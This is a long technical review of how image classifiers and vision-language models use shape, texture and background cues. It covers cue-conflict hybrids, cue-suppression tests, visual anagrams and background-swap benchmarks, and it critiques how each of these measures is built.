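An image generator can serve as a classifier by choosing the label whose description, according to the generator, best fits the picture. Imagen's shape bias of 99% when used this way led to speculation that learning to generate pictures makes a model see more as people do. Wolff and colleagues found a simpler explanation, which is that Imagen shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels and so removes fine texture. When they shrank the hybrids in the same way and enlarged them again, OpenCLIP's shape bias rose from 60% to 91%. Blurring the hybrids raised it to 96%, the same as for people.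 The model had not changed, so its shape bias depends heavily on how much fine detail the images contain. Blurring also lowered OpenCLIP's average accuracy across the whole benchmark, which includes many other kinds of altered picture, from 78% to 72%.

### Can a prompt change the answer?

Vision-language models combine an image network with a language model to answer questions about pictures. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) showed these models the hybrids and asked which of the 16 listed categories fitted best. Shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. Many of these models contain the same image network, a version of CLIP that scores about 60% by itself, and most of the models scored higher.

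The researchers then asked explicitly for the shape or the texture, and used another language model to search for more effective wordings. Shape bias in one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, ranged from 49% to 72% depending on the prompt, with little change in how often the model named one of the two cues. The search used the test pictures, so the wordings might work less well on new pictures. Prompts often shifted answers towards texture more easily than towards shape. People are also hard to steer. When Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore the shape and click on the texture, shape bias fell only to about 70%.

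The models also relied strongly on one cue. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and texture categories were the two most probable answers for only 17.7% of the hybrids. The image network's output still contained information about both cues, which suggests that the language model discards one of them.

In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Qwen3.5, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 4, on seven other conflicts between cues. The one closest to shape against texture combines the coarse, blurry content of one picture with the fine detail of another. People chose the coarse content 79.5% of the time, and no model did so more than 61.0% of the time. When given targeted prompts, the four models that the researchers tried to steer followed the requested cue in 48% to 68% of their answers. But prompts could make the same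 models choose the left half of a picture, or text printed across it, more than 98% of the time.

The difference probably depends on which cues the image network passes to the language model, since a prompt can only select among those. Simple classifiers could identify left and right almost perfectly from the models' internal layers, but their accuracy for coarse and fine content was at most 72%. Larger Qwen3.5 models were easier to steer, whereas the 2024 study found no sign that size helped.

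### What the hybrids mix together

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to the experiment's design. First, the texture cue contains more than texture. Style transfer also brings over colour and pieces of contour, and a texture made of many bottles is full of small bottle shapes. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of this leakage. It compares how well networks recognised each category in the hybrids, in silhouettes and in edge drawings. Accuracy on the hybrids' shape cue correlated mainly with accuracy on edge drawings and barely with accuracy on silhouettes. Accuracy on the texture cue also correlated with accuracy on these pure shape pictures.

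The original results therefore show that local detail often outweighed the overall outline. "Texture" is an accurate name for that detail in categories like elephants, where it is the skin, but much less so for bottles and chairs.

The second objection is that texture can occupy far more of the picture than the object does, because style transfer also covers the white background of the original image. CNNs add up evidence from all positions, which gives the texture an advantage. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) tested this by fading the background texture in steps, and the shape bias of every model rose. Geirhos and colleagues had already tested images with white backgrounds, made by cutting textures to the silhouettes of objects. The CNNs had a weaker texture bias on these images, while people still favoured shape.

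A score such as 22% therefore depends partly on how the experimenters filled the frame. The difference between people and networks is more robust, because people saw the same overfilled hybrids and still chose the shape.

The third objection is that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure. Burgert and colleagues suggest this possibility but do not claim to have measured it. The control experiment in which people tried to report the texture can't rule it out, since those participants answered on the same kind of screen. But the icons can't explain the networks' low scores, because the networks were never shown them.

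Another problem is that people often cannot tell what the texture is. Kim and colleagues asked 88 participants to name either the shape or the texture in pictures from the test. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 when everyone agrees, 0 when agreement is no better than chance), was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. In some hybrids the shape is lost instead, as when elephant skin covers a keyboard so thoroughly that the keys disappear.

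People had recognised nearly all of the 48 texture pictures before style transfer, so the transfer must have made many of them unrecognisable. This weakens the result for humans more than for networks. Someone who answers "cat" may not have recognised the elephant skin, in which case they had no conflict to resolve. The 96% still shows that people can identify a shape despite a misleading texture, but it is poor evidence of how they would choose between two equally clear cues.

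### What the score leaves out

Mapping 1,000 labels to 16 categories can make a wrong answer count as correct. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a network's first choice is "rabbit", followed by "cat" and "dog". If the 16 categories don't include rabbits, "cat" moves up to first place and counts as a shape answer for a cat-shaped hybrid.

The measured shape bias depends heavily on which labels the networks are allowed to use. Kim and colleagues averaged results over a set of CNNs trained on ImageNet and found 4% shape answers and 21% texture answers with all labels available, and 20% and 30% with restricted labels. Applying the shape-bias formula to these averages gives 16% (4/25) in the first case and 40% (20/50) in the second. Texture answers are more common in both cases.

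The formula also hides how often a network recognises either cue. Kim and colleagues compare two imaginary networks. One names the shape for 8% of the hybrids and the texture for 2%, while the other names the shape for 80% and the texture for 20%. On 1,200 hybrids, the first gives 96 shape answers, 24 texture answers and 1,080 answers that match neither. The second gives 960 shape answers and 240 texture answers, and never misses. Yet

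8 / (8 + 2) = 80 / (80 + 20) = 80%.

Two networks can both prefer shape to texture by four to one when they name either cue, even if one of them recognises almost nothing. Hermann and colleagues' data include a milder case. An AlexNet trained on labels gave 17.5% shape answers and 41.2% texture answers, and one trained to group altered copies of a picture gave 12.6% and 29.5%. Both have a shape bias (the share of shape answers among those naming either cue) of about 30%, although the second network identified both cues less often.

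For the same reason, a network's score can rise without the network getting better at recognising shape. AlexNet scored 47.0% after learning to detect whether pictures were rotated, 17 points higher than with ordinary training. Its shape answers rose only from 17.5% to 21.6%, while its texture answers fell from 41.2% to 24.3%. If the texture answers had stayed the same, the score would have been about 34%. Kim and colleagues raised the shape bias of ResNets by storing their internal numbers with less precision, which also made the networks less accurate on ordinary pictures. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) found that three training methods known to raise shape bias did little or nothing to help networks recognise objects by the arrangement of their parts.

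Reporting the shape and texture answers separately, as Hermann and colleagues do, largely solves this problem. The ratio still describes whether a network's answers match shape or texture more often, among those that match one of the two.

Comparisons across models are harder to interpret, and shape bias is not a general measure of their quality. Hermann and colleagues found that shape bias rose with ImageNet accuracy among 16 architectures trained in the same way. When they used only ResNet-50 and varied the augmentation of its training images, a higher shape bias generally went with lower accuracy. Kim and colleagues found a similar reversal and take it as a sign that the hybrids are unreliable. The reversal could also be real, since a better architecture might improve both accuracy and the use of shape, while training on blurred and distorted images might increase the use of shape but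 lower accuracy.

Burgert and colleagues' broadest objection is that preferring a cue when cues conflict is different from relying on it in normal use. A network may follow the texture in a hybrid because the texture is more conspicuous there, yet still depend on shape in ordinary photographs, where the two cues agree. Hybrids show which cue tends to determine the label when the two disagree, but not how much accuracy the network would lose without the other cue. For example, a network could classify every cat with elephant skin as an elephant and still fail to recognise an ordinary cat with a scrambled outline.

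## Removing or isolating one cue at a time

Researchers can estimate how much accuracy a network would lose without a cue by weakening that cue in ordinary photographs and leaving the others as intact as possible. They can also show the network one cue alone. Neither method needs pictures in which two cues disagree, like the cat with elephant skin.

Removing a cue and isolating it can give different impressions of the same network. Suppose a classifier outputs "cow" whenever it detects either a cow's outline or a cow's hide. Removing just one of these cues doesn't reduce its accuracy, because the other is still there, but showing each cue alone reveals that either is sufficient. A large loss of accuracy when a cue is removed is evidence that a network depends on it, but a small loss doesn't prove that the network doesn't use it, since another cue may be enough to produce the label.

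### Weakening shape, texture and colour

Burgert and colleagues suppress each cue with a different transformation. For shape, they cut the picture into a grid of squares and shuffle them. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a 3 × 3 grid gives squares about 75 pixels wide. Shuffling these breaks up the object's overall outline but leaves many of its parts whole, so they count it as suppressing global shape. A 6 × 6 grid gives squares about 37 pixels wide and also cuts through the parts, so they count it as suppressing local shape.

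A bilateral filter reduces texture by replacing each pixel with an average of its neighbours, giving more weight to those of a similar colour. It smooths a dog's fur but keeps the edge between the dog and the sky fairly sharp. Converting the picture to greyscale removes colour.

They checked the shape and texture transformations on 800 ImageNet pictures with four measures. Two measure texture by how much brightness varies within small windows and how much of the picture's variation is at very fine scales. The other two measure shape by comparing the edges, and the direction in which brightness changes, before and after the transformation. The table gives the average of each pair, where 1 means no change from the original.

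| Transformation | Texture remaining | Shape remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Box blur | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Shuffled squares (6 × 6) | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Rotated squares (6 × 6) | 1.00 | 0.29 |

The bilateral filter preserves shape best of the three smoothing methods but leaves about half of the texture by these measures. Shuffling leaves less than a fifth of the shape. Its texture scores also cannot show whether the new edges between squares have added fine detail that was not in the photograph, because the formulas cap every score at 1.

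The main experiment used 50 pictures from each of 16 everyday categories. Twenty people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, in only one of its versions. They then chose from a list of written category names instead of icons. The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
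|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt V2 (a recent CNN) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| MobileNetV3 (a small CNN) | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| ViT (a vision transformer) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP (a vision transformer trained on captions) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

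Suppressing local shape reduced performance the most in every row. The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, so the rise from 28% to 62% must come from training. The modern recipe trains for longer and alters the training pictures more heavily. It doesn't work for every architecture, since MobileNetV3 also had modern training and kept only 22%. CLIP came closest to people on most of the four tests, which Burgert and colleagues attribute to learning from language. The size of its training set, 400 million captioned pictures, is another possible reason.

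People only had to pick a category, but a network's answer counted only if it gave the right category a probability above 0.5. When the researchers accepted each network's top answer instead, the basic ResNet-50 kept 36% under local shape suppression and ConvNeXt V2 kept 75%, almost the same as people. The order of the cues did not change.

The 800 pictures were also easy, because the researchers mostly chose those that a ResNet-50 had classified with the most confidence. On the full set of 1,000 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. Removing texture thus reduced accuracy by nearly twice as much as on the easy pictures. One likely reason is that many of the 1,000 labels are narrow, and fur helps more in distinguishing two breeds of dog than in distinguishing a dog from a car. Local shape still mattered more than texture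 in 88% of the classes. Exceptions that depended unusually little on local shape include corn, zebras, spider's webs and stone walls.

### Shuffled shapes or unfamiliar pictures?

A network may fail on a picture cut into squares and shuffled because shuffling removes the shape, or because it adds straight seams that were absent from the training photographs. Burgert and colleagues tested the second explanation by copying the two-pixel-wide seams from a shuffled picture onto the unshuffled original. The seams interrupt some contours, so this control also removes a little shape.

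| | 4 × 4 grid, seams only | 4 × 4 grid, shuffled | 8 × 8 grid, seams only | 8 × 8 grid, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 81% | 55% | 54% | 7% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 84% | 55% | 34% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 96% | 86% | 91% | 35% |

Shuffling always did more damage than the seams alone, so the seams do not explain the whole effect, but they explain much of it for some networks. On the 8 × 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 lost 46 points from the seams alone, half of what it lost from shuffling. ConvNeXt V2 lost only nine points from the seams. Comparing these two networks on shuffled pictures therefore reflects both their use of shape and their tolerance of grid lines. The 6 × 6 grid has no such control, so the seams' share of the drop to 28% is unknown.

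The modern recipe includes training pictures with a rectangle blanked out or replaced by a piece of another photograph. These resemble shuffled pictures more than ordinary photographs do, which Burgert and colleagues acknowledge could affect their results. In the control, the seams alone hurt both ResNet-50s about equally on the 8 × 8 grid, but the modern one still did much better on shuffled pictures. This is some evidence that it had not merely learned to ignore straight edges, though it may have become used to objects with missing or misplaced pieces.

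Another way to look for artefacts is to suppress the same cue by a different method. Rotating the squares, blurring the whole picture and swapping the colour channels gave broadly the same results across the datasets as shuffling, bilateral filtering and greyscale. The exceptions were two medical datasets, where networks trained on pictures of skin lesions and blood cells performed better on rotated squares than on shuffled ones.

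### Everyday, medical and satellite pictures

The same transformations work on pictures that have no "elephant" or "bottle" category, which is an advantage over the hybrids. Burgert and colleagues applied them to ResNet-50s trained on five datasets from each of three fields. Because the number of classes varies, they rescaled the results:

relative accuracy = (accuracy after suppression − chance) / (original accuracy − chance).

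If a two-class network's accuracy drops from 90% to 60%, the simple ratio is 67%. But guessing would get half of the answers right, so the rescaled figure is (60 − 50) / (90 − 50), or 25%.

For networks that classify everyday photographs, suppressing shape lowered accuracy the most, while suppressing texture or colour had little effect. Shape mattered less on the medical datasets, and converting images to greyscale lowered accuracy substantially on most of them. Chest X-rays were an exception because they have no colour. Suppressing texture lowered accuracy moderately on tissue slides and blood cells but had little effect on retinas and skin lesions. On satellite and aerial pictures, suppressing texture lowered accuracy on all five datasets, and removing colour also lowered it noticeably.

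These patterns partly reflect the labels, since cutting an image into squares and shuffling them leaves farmland recognisable but breaks up a teapot. The results also depend on pretraining. In the main results, the everyday networks were pretrained on ImageNet, while the medical and satellite networks were trained from scratch. When the satellite networks were also pretrained on ImageNet, suppressing texture or colour did up to 20% less damage in some cases. Everyday networks trained from scratch became more sensitive to losing texture and colour. The differences between fields broadly remained, but pretraining explains part of their size.

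### Showing one cue alone

Kim and colleagues built the REFINED-BIAS test from pictures that contain only shape or only texture. They define texture as a pattern that repeats within patches of various sizes, and shape as geometric structure that doesn't repeat, whether in the outline or the parts. They chose ten ImageNet categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses and clocks, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. The test has 6,000 pictures, 300 for each category.

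To make a shape picture, software finds the object, blurs its interior to remove the surface pattern, and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture picture, it cuts patches of four sizes from inside the object, away from the outline, and rearranges them without leaving a visible grid. People named the right category for 99% of the shape pictures and 87% of the texture pictures. In a parallel study with the hybrids, the figures were 78% for shape and 42% for texture.

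Each network ranks all of ImageNet's labels for each picture, and its sensitivity to a cue is the mean reciprocal rank of the correct label:

sensitivity = (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_N) / N,

where r is the position of the correct label in the ranking and N is the number of pictures. Suppose a network sees four shape pictures and ranks the correct label first, second, fourth and tenth. Its shape sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.1) / 4, or about 0.46. If the ranks for four texture pictures are first, first, second and fifth, its texture sensitivity is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.2) / 4, or about 0.68. Its shape preference is the shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two, here about 0.41.

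A conventionally trained ResNet-50 had a shape sensitivity of 0.563 and a texture sensitivity of 0.568, so its preference was almost exactly even, whereas its shape bias on the hybrids was 22%. The even result means that the network recognises drawings of hourglasses about as well as rearranged patches of strawberry, not that it gives shape and texture equal weight in a photograph. The two scores come from different categories, which Kim and colleagues selected because one cue is distinctive in each. When they tried less distinctive categories, training methods meant to encourage the use of shape no longer produced a significant shift towards it.

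The separate scores are most useful for comparing versions of one architecture. Kim and colleagues tested 32 ResNet-50s trained in different ways and found that those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture. One modern recipe raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 80.3%, shape sensitivity from 0.56 to 0.75, and texture sensitivity from 0.57 to 0.74. Adversarial training uses pictures with tiny changes designed to fool the network. Its strongest version raised shape bias on the hybrids from 22% to 74% but lowered shape sensitivity to 0.43 and texture sensitivity to 0.50.

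The link between accuracy and using both cues does not hold across CNN architectures, where more accurate designs were generally better at shape and worse at texture. BagNet-17, which can only use patches of 17 by 17 pixels, had a texture sensitivity of 0.80, a shape sensitivity of 0.10 and an ImageNet accuracy of 59%. ResNet-152 had a texture sensitivity of 0.52, a shape sensitivity of 0.64 and an accuracy of 78%. Even among the ResNet-50s, the link is a correlation. Better training might improve recognition of almost any picture of an ImageNet category, including drawings and patches, without the use of both cues causing the higher accuracy.

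### The same pieces, two animals

A contour drawing still contains local parts, such as an ear or the handle of a cup, so a network can recognise the object without using the overall arrangement of those parts. Doshi and colleagues isolate the arrangement with visual anagrams, which are pairs of pictures made of the same 16 square pieces in a different order. For example, one picture shows a wolf and the other an elephant.

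They made the pairs with a diffusion model, which creates a picture by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, the model estimated the noise twice, once with the canvas's 16 squares in their original order and once with them rearranged. The researchers put the second estimate back into the original order and combined it with the first. Gradually, the picture showed one animal in each arrangement.

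The first set has 72 pairs drawn from nine kinds of animal. A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly. Random guessing would succeed about 1.2% of the time (1/81). A network that used only which pieces a picture contains, ignoring their arrangement, would give the same answer to both pictures and score zero.

ResNet-50 got 16.7% of the pairs right, or 12 of 72. ImageNet accuracy reveals little about this ability, as two vision transformers of the same size show. One, trained on labels, had an ImageNet accuracy of 76.4% and got 23.6% of the pairs right. The other, SigLIP, trained on pictures with captions, had an ImageNet accuracy of 75.0% and got 77.8% right. DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels or captions, got 61.1% right in its base size. The best of the 86 models scored nearly as well as people. When the researchers repeated the test with 1,440 pairs,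 the models' scores correlated with their scores on the first set at r = 0.99.

Rearranging the squares also creates new patterns at the seams, and a network might recognise the animals from those. BagNets can use patterns that cross the seams but cannot combine distant parts of a picture, so they should do well if the seam patterns are enough to recognise the animals. They got between 1.4% and 5.5% of the pairs right.

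Doshi and colleagues also intervened inside the transformers. When they let each patch in one of DINOv2's middle layers exchange information only with patches up to two steps away, the score fell sharply. Blocking those nearby exchanges and keeping the distant ones made little difference. This is causal evidence that DINOv2 solves anagrams by combining distant parts of the picture. How a transformer represents position also matters. The label-trained transformer scored 23.6%, while a version that encodes the positions of patches relative to one another scored 51.4%. According to *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), high-scoring models keep this spatial information intact into their deeper layers while distant parts of the picture change how they represent each patch.

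The anagrams look like black-on-grey paintings, and few networks have been trained on many such images. But even low-scoring models can often identify one of the two animals, so the painted style is probably not the main reason for their low scores. The test covers only nine animals, and a network that fails it may still use the arrangement of parts in ordinary photographs.

### Was it texture after all?

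Burgert and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-trained CNNs rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. Whether this contradicts Geirhos and colleagues depends on how each study distinguishes local shape from texture.

| Study | Counts as texture | Counts as shape |
|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues | What style transfer carries over from the texture picture, including small contours | The layout of the object picture |
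| Burgert and colleagues | Repeated patterns and fine surface detail | Outlines and parts |
| Kim and colleagues | A pattern that repeats in patches of several sizes | Structure that does not repeat, in outlines and parts |
| Doshi and colleagues | The content of the 16 squares | The arrangement of the squares |

If the texture picture in a hybrid shows many small bottles, the outline of each bottle belongs to the texture cue. Burgert and colleagues would call that outline local shape. In an anagram, an outline that fits inside one square is part of the local content that both pictures share. Some of the disagreement is therefore about names, and a network that relied on such outlines could count as "texture-biased" in 2018 and "shape-reliant" in 2025 without having changed.

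The shuffling results count against the claim that CNNs classify mainly by texture in the strict sense. A texture has roughly the same statistics in every patch, so a network that used only texture should be almost as accurate on shuffled images. ResNet-50 kept only 28% of its accuracy on the 6 × 6 grid, and on the coarser 4 × 4 grid it lost far more accuracy from shuffling than from the seams alone. It must depend on structure larger than the squares, or on parts that the cuts destroy.

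There is still good evidence that local detail matters more to these networks than the overall outline. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when large squares of the image changed places, and it solved only 12 of the 72 anagrams. Its final layer also represented two different animals as more alike when they were made of the same pieces. In the final layer of the strongest transformers, sharing pieces made almost no difference.

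The 83% would be weak evidence by itself, because people kept 97% in the same test even though they can use outlines. They did not need the whole outline when the parts were recognisable. Similarly, the 80% that ResNet-50 kept after texture was filtered doesn't show that texture has little influence when it is present. The filter also left about half of the texture, so comparing 80% with 28% compares a partial removal of one cue with a much more complete removal of the other.

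The tests also give different results for training on repainted pictures. Kim and colleagues assume that this training should make networks prefer shape. They credit REFINED-BIAS because its scores show this effect and criticise the suppression test because its scores do not. On the anagrams, the training made little or no difference. These results are compatible if the training teaches networks to recognise contours and parts but not to combine them into a whole, since contour drawings contain both the parts and the whole, and only the anagrams hold the parts constant.

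## Changing the background while keeping the object

Shape and texture are hard to separate because both belong to the object. The background has its own pixels, so an experimenter can cut around a cow and put a different scene behind it. A background swap has three steps:

1. Mark the pixels that belong to the object, by hand or with software. The result is a mask, which works like a stencil.
2. Keep the pixels inside the mask and replace the others with a plain colour or with scenery from another photograph. If that photograph contains an object of its own, remove it and fill the hole.
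3. Run the same classifier on both versions and compare its outputs.

Changing the background is an intervention because the experimenter chooses the new background regardless of the object. Over many photographs, the difference in accuracy between two kinds of background measures how much the classifier uses the background.

An easier method is to sort existing photographs by background and compare the classifier's accuracy on each group. This leaves every picture intact, but the groups may differ in more than their backgrounds.

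### From camera traps to swapped backgrounds

Beery and colleagues sorted camera-trap pictures by location, and their network made about twice as many errors at unfamiliar sites. Camera traps suit this design because each one stays in place, so its background hardly changes between pictures. They also fire automatically, so no photographer chooses a typical scene. But the lighting and the camera changed from site to site along with the scenery.

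In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) swapped the backgrounds of ImageNet pictures. They grouped the pictures into nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles, with 450 test pictures in each. They used software to cut out the objects and discarded bad cut-outs from the test set by hand. Each object was then pasted onto the background of another picture, from either the same class or a random one. For a background-only version, they covered the rectangle around the object with copies of a strip of the surrounding scenery.

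The table shows results for two ResNet-50s, one trained only on the nine classes and one trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Random guessing would score 11%.

| Test pictures | Trained on nine classes | Trained on 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Object on scenery from the same class | 89.9% | 82.3% |
| Object on scenery from a random class | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Scenery only | 43.6% | 17.8% |

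Xiao and colleagues compare the second row with the third. Both contain cut and pasted objects, so the difference between them reflects the class of the background. It is 14.3 points for the first network and 6.0 for the second. Comparing only the original pictures with the random swaps would make the networks look about equally dependent on backgrounds, since they lose 20.7 and 19.9 points. But much of that loss occurs even when the new background comes from the right class.

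The rest of the loss, 6.4 points for the first network and 13.9 for the second, comes from pasting or from losing the particular scene. The second network may be more sensitive to the particular scene because it has to distinguish narrower classes. "Same class" means only the same broad group, so a same-class swap can put a penguin in a forest, and the 6.0 points may understate how much the second network uses backgrounds.

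The researchers also looked for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that led the network to output the background's class. A single insect background had this effect on up to 52% of the objects that weren't insects. The 87.5% figure depends on how many backgrounds the search can choose from. If every background misled the network on just 1% of objects, independently of the others, a search through 200 backgrounds would find at least one that worked for about 87% of the objects.

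As ImageNet accuracy rose across newer networks, their accuracy on scenery alone also rose, but their accuracy on objects with mismatched backgrounds rose faster, which is somewhat encouraging.

### Needing the background or being misled by it

A network can fail after a background swap because it has lost a helpful background or because the new one leads it to choose another label. Testing on a plain background helps distinguish these causes. For example, two classifiers could each classify 100 photographs of cows, first on their original pasture, then on plain grey, then on desert sand.

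| Cows recognised | Own pasture | Plain grey | Desert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Classifier B | 90 | 90 | 60 |

Moving the cows from pasture to desert makes each classifier misclassify 30 cows that it had classified correctly. Classifier A relies on the pasture to recognise those 30 cows, since it already misclassifies them when the grass is removed, and adding sand causes no further errors. Classifier B recognises all 90 cows without a background but misclassifies 30 of them when the sand is added.

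Real networks lose accuracy both when helpful scenery is removed and when misleading scenery is added. Xiao and colleagues tested objects on scenery from the right class, on black, and on scenery that always came from a wrong class. Their nine-class ResNet-50 scored 89.9%, 84.1% and 71.2% respectively, so removing helpful scenery lowered its accuracy by about 6 points and adding misleading scenery lowered it by another 13. The same architecture trained on a quarter as many pictures scored 73.8%, 63.2% and 48.8%, losing about 11 and 14 points. Black is an unusual background for a photograph, which could inflate the first loss, but in *How Far Is Too Far?* accuracy varied little between black, white and patterned noise.

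This distinction matters for one of the best-known results of *Noise or Signal*. The paper reports that the network trained on the smaller set needed the background for about 35% of pictures and was fooled by it on only 3%. It counts a picture as needing its background if the network classifies the original correctly but fails when the object is placed on random scenery. Classifier B's 30 cows would meet that definition, although B doesn't need the pasture. The count also includes failures caused by damage from pasting, so 35% is probably too high.

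The 3% has the opposite problem. It is the share of pictures that the network got wrong originally and right after the swap. Most objects in ImageNet appear in typical places, where the background rarely misleads the network, so this figure is weak evidence of how the network would do in unusual places.

### CLIP on unusual backgrounds

Results on CounterAnimal, a dataset from 2024, appeared to show that the size and variety of CLIP's training data do not weaken its reliance on backgrounds. As *SwordBench* (2026) describes it, the dataset contains 45 kinds of animal, each photographed in its usual habitat and in an uncommon one, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP models were markedly less accurate on the photographs in uncommon habitats.

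One approach sorts photographs of animals into two groups, those with usual backgrounds and those with unusual ones. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) notes that these photographs are natural and unedited, so they have no pasted edges. But an animal on an unusual background may also be further away, in a different pose or partly hidden. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested this by replacing the backgrounds in both groups with grey and cropping around the animals. The gap in accuracy between the groups remained, so the background alone cannot explain the original gap.

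*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) reports that CounterAnimal's photographs were divided into an easy and a hard set using CLIP's own accuracy. If so, some loss of accuracy on the hard set is built into the test.

They also tried to identify which parts of a picture led to each misclassification. Their method groups similar patches of the picture, blocks one group at a time inside the network, and records how much the predicted label's score falls. If the important patches lie mostly outside the object, they call the error background-driven. One CLIP model misclassified 32.1% of the easy pictures and 46.6% of the hard ones, but only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors were background-driven. Background-driven errors therefore occurred on 2.0% of all easy pictures and 3.4% of all hard ones, which explains only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rates. Most errors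 were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

This method can detect errors caused by a misleading background, but not those caused by the absence of a background the model relies on. Suppose a model recognises a water ouzel, a small bird that lives by streams, only when it is near water. The model might label a water ouzel on dry rock as some other small bird. The evidence for that wrong label would lie on the bird, so the method would not attribute the error to the background, even though a stream would have prevented it.

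Agarwal and colleagues then built COVAR, a test with real interventions. They took 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes and had an image-editing model put each object into 20 settings, including a snowy landscape, a railway track and a living room. The same CLIP model's accuracy fell by an average of 24 points. It hardly fell for chimpanzees and warplanes, but fell by more than 50 points for slugs and water ouzels.

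They tested 18 CLIP-type models. The last column of the table shows each model's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors that were background-driven.

| Model (training data) | Accuracy on new backgrounds | Background-driven share of errors | Background-driven errors, as a share of all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (OpenAI) | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5% |
| ViT-L/14 (LAION-2B) | 59.7% | 16.9% | 6.8% |
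| ViT-bigG/14 (LAION-2B) | 61.6% | 17.8% | 6.8% |
| SigLIP 2 B/32 (WebLI) | 54.8% | 36.0% | 16.3% |
| ViT-H/14, high resolution (DFN-5B) | 65.2% | 15.9% | 5.5% |

The two LAION-2B models learned from the same data, and the much larger one made just as many background-driven errors. The number after the slash in a model's name is the patch width in pixels. Larger patches seem to increase reliance on the background, since a SigLIP 2 model with patches half as wide had a background-driven share of only 19.8%. OpenAI's models did not show this pattern.

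The first model in the table makes background-driven errors on 7.5% of pictures, far less than its 24-point fall in accuracy. Most of the fall must come from the loss of helpful scenery, unless the editing damaged the objects, in which case some of it comes from that damage. COVAR has no direct equivalent of the same-class swap in *Noise or Signal*, but its pictures would allow a similar test, such as comparing edited zebras on a savanna with edited zebras in a living room.

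Object size also matters. When the researchers shrank objects by up to a factor of eight and generated more scenery around them, the accuracy of a ViT-L/14 trained on the DataComp-1B dataset fell from 62.2% to 32.6%. Its background-driven errors rose from about 6% to 20% of all pictures. In one example, CLIP classified a shrunken elephant on a railway track as a freight car. Relying on the scenery is more understandable when the object is too small to show much detail, but the label is still wrong.

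### Greater and smaller mismatches

Most swap tests treat a background as either right or wrong, but *How Far Is Too Far?* measures degrees of mismatch. It uses about 950,000 composites, made by removing the objects from 1,137 ImageNet pictures, filling the holes, and pasting other objects into a sample of 260 of these scenes. Each new object is ranked by how far its class is from the original object's class. If the scene originally contained a hen, for example, another bird is a small mismatch. The distance is based on how similarly trained classifiers represent the two classes, averaged over ten classifiers.

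All 35 models, including CLIP, became less accurate as the mismatch grew, losing between 9 and 19 points from the closest pairs to the most distant. Natural scenes caused most of the decline, while some scenes with human surroundings, such as rooms or roads, made mismatched objects easier to recognise. The decline also depends on measuring mismatch by visual similarity as classifiers represent it, since distances based on word meanings gave differently shaped curves.

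In some of the failures, the network had detected the object. The study examined a vision transformer patch by patch and found pictures in which many patches indicated the right class but the final answer was wrong. In nearly 99% of these cases, the right label was among the network's top five predictions. This suggests that better use of information already in the network could prevent some errors, though it doesn't show why the information was lost.

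COVAR and this test cover conventional classifiers and CLIP-type models, but not the larger multimodal models that answer questions in conversation, so their results may not apply to them.

### The right outline with the wrong label

A network can also locate an object accurately but label it based on the background. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues, 2026) shows this in segmentation networks, which assign a label to every pixel. It uses two datasets, one of land birds and water birds pasted onto scenes of land or water, and one of ordinary photographs of cats and dogs sorted into indoor and outdoor scenes.

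They trained networks on two versions of each dataset. In one, the scene carried no information about the animal. In the other, it matched the animal in 95% of pictures, with most cats indoors and most dogs outdoors. The test pictures contained every combination of animal and scene equally often. They then sorted the animal's pixels by whether the network labelled them correctly, as the other animal, or as background. The table shows results for a network built on a ResNet-50 and trained in the standard way.

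| Dataset and match between scene and animal in training | Correct animal | Other animal | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 50% | 91.6% | 5.7% | 2.6% |
| Birds, 95% | 83.4% | 12.6% | 4.0% |
| Cats and dogs, 50% | 80.6% | 8.4% | 11.0% |
| Cats and dogs, 95% | 77.4% | 11.6% | 10.9% |

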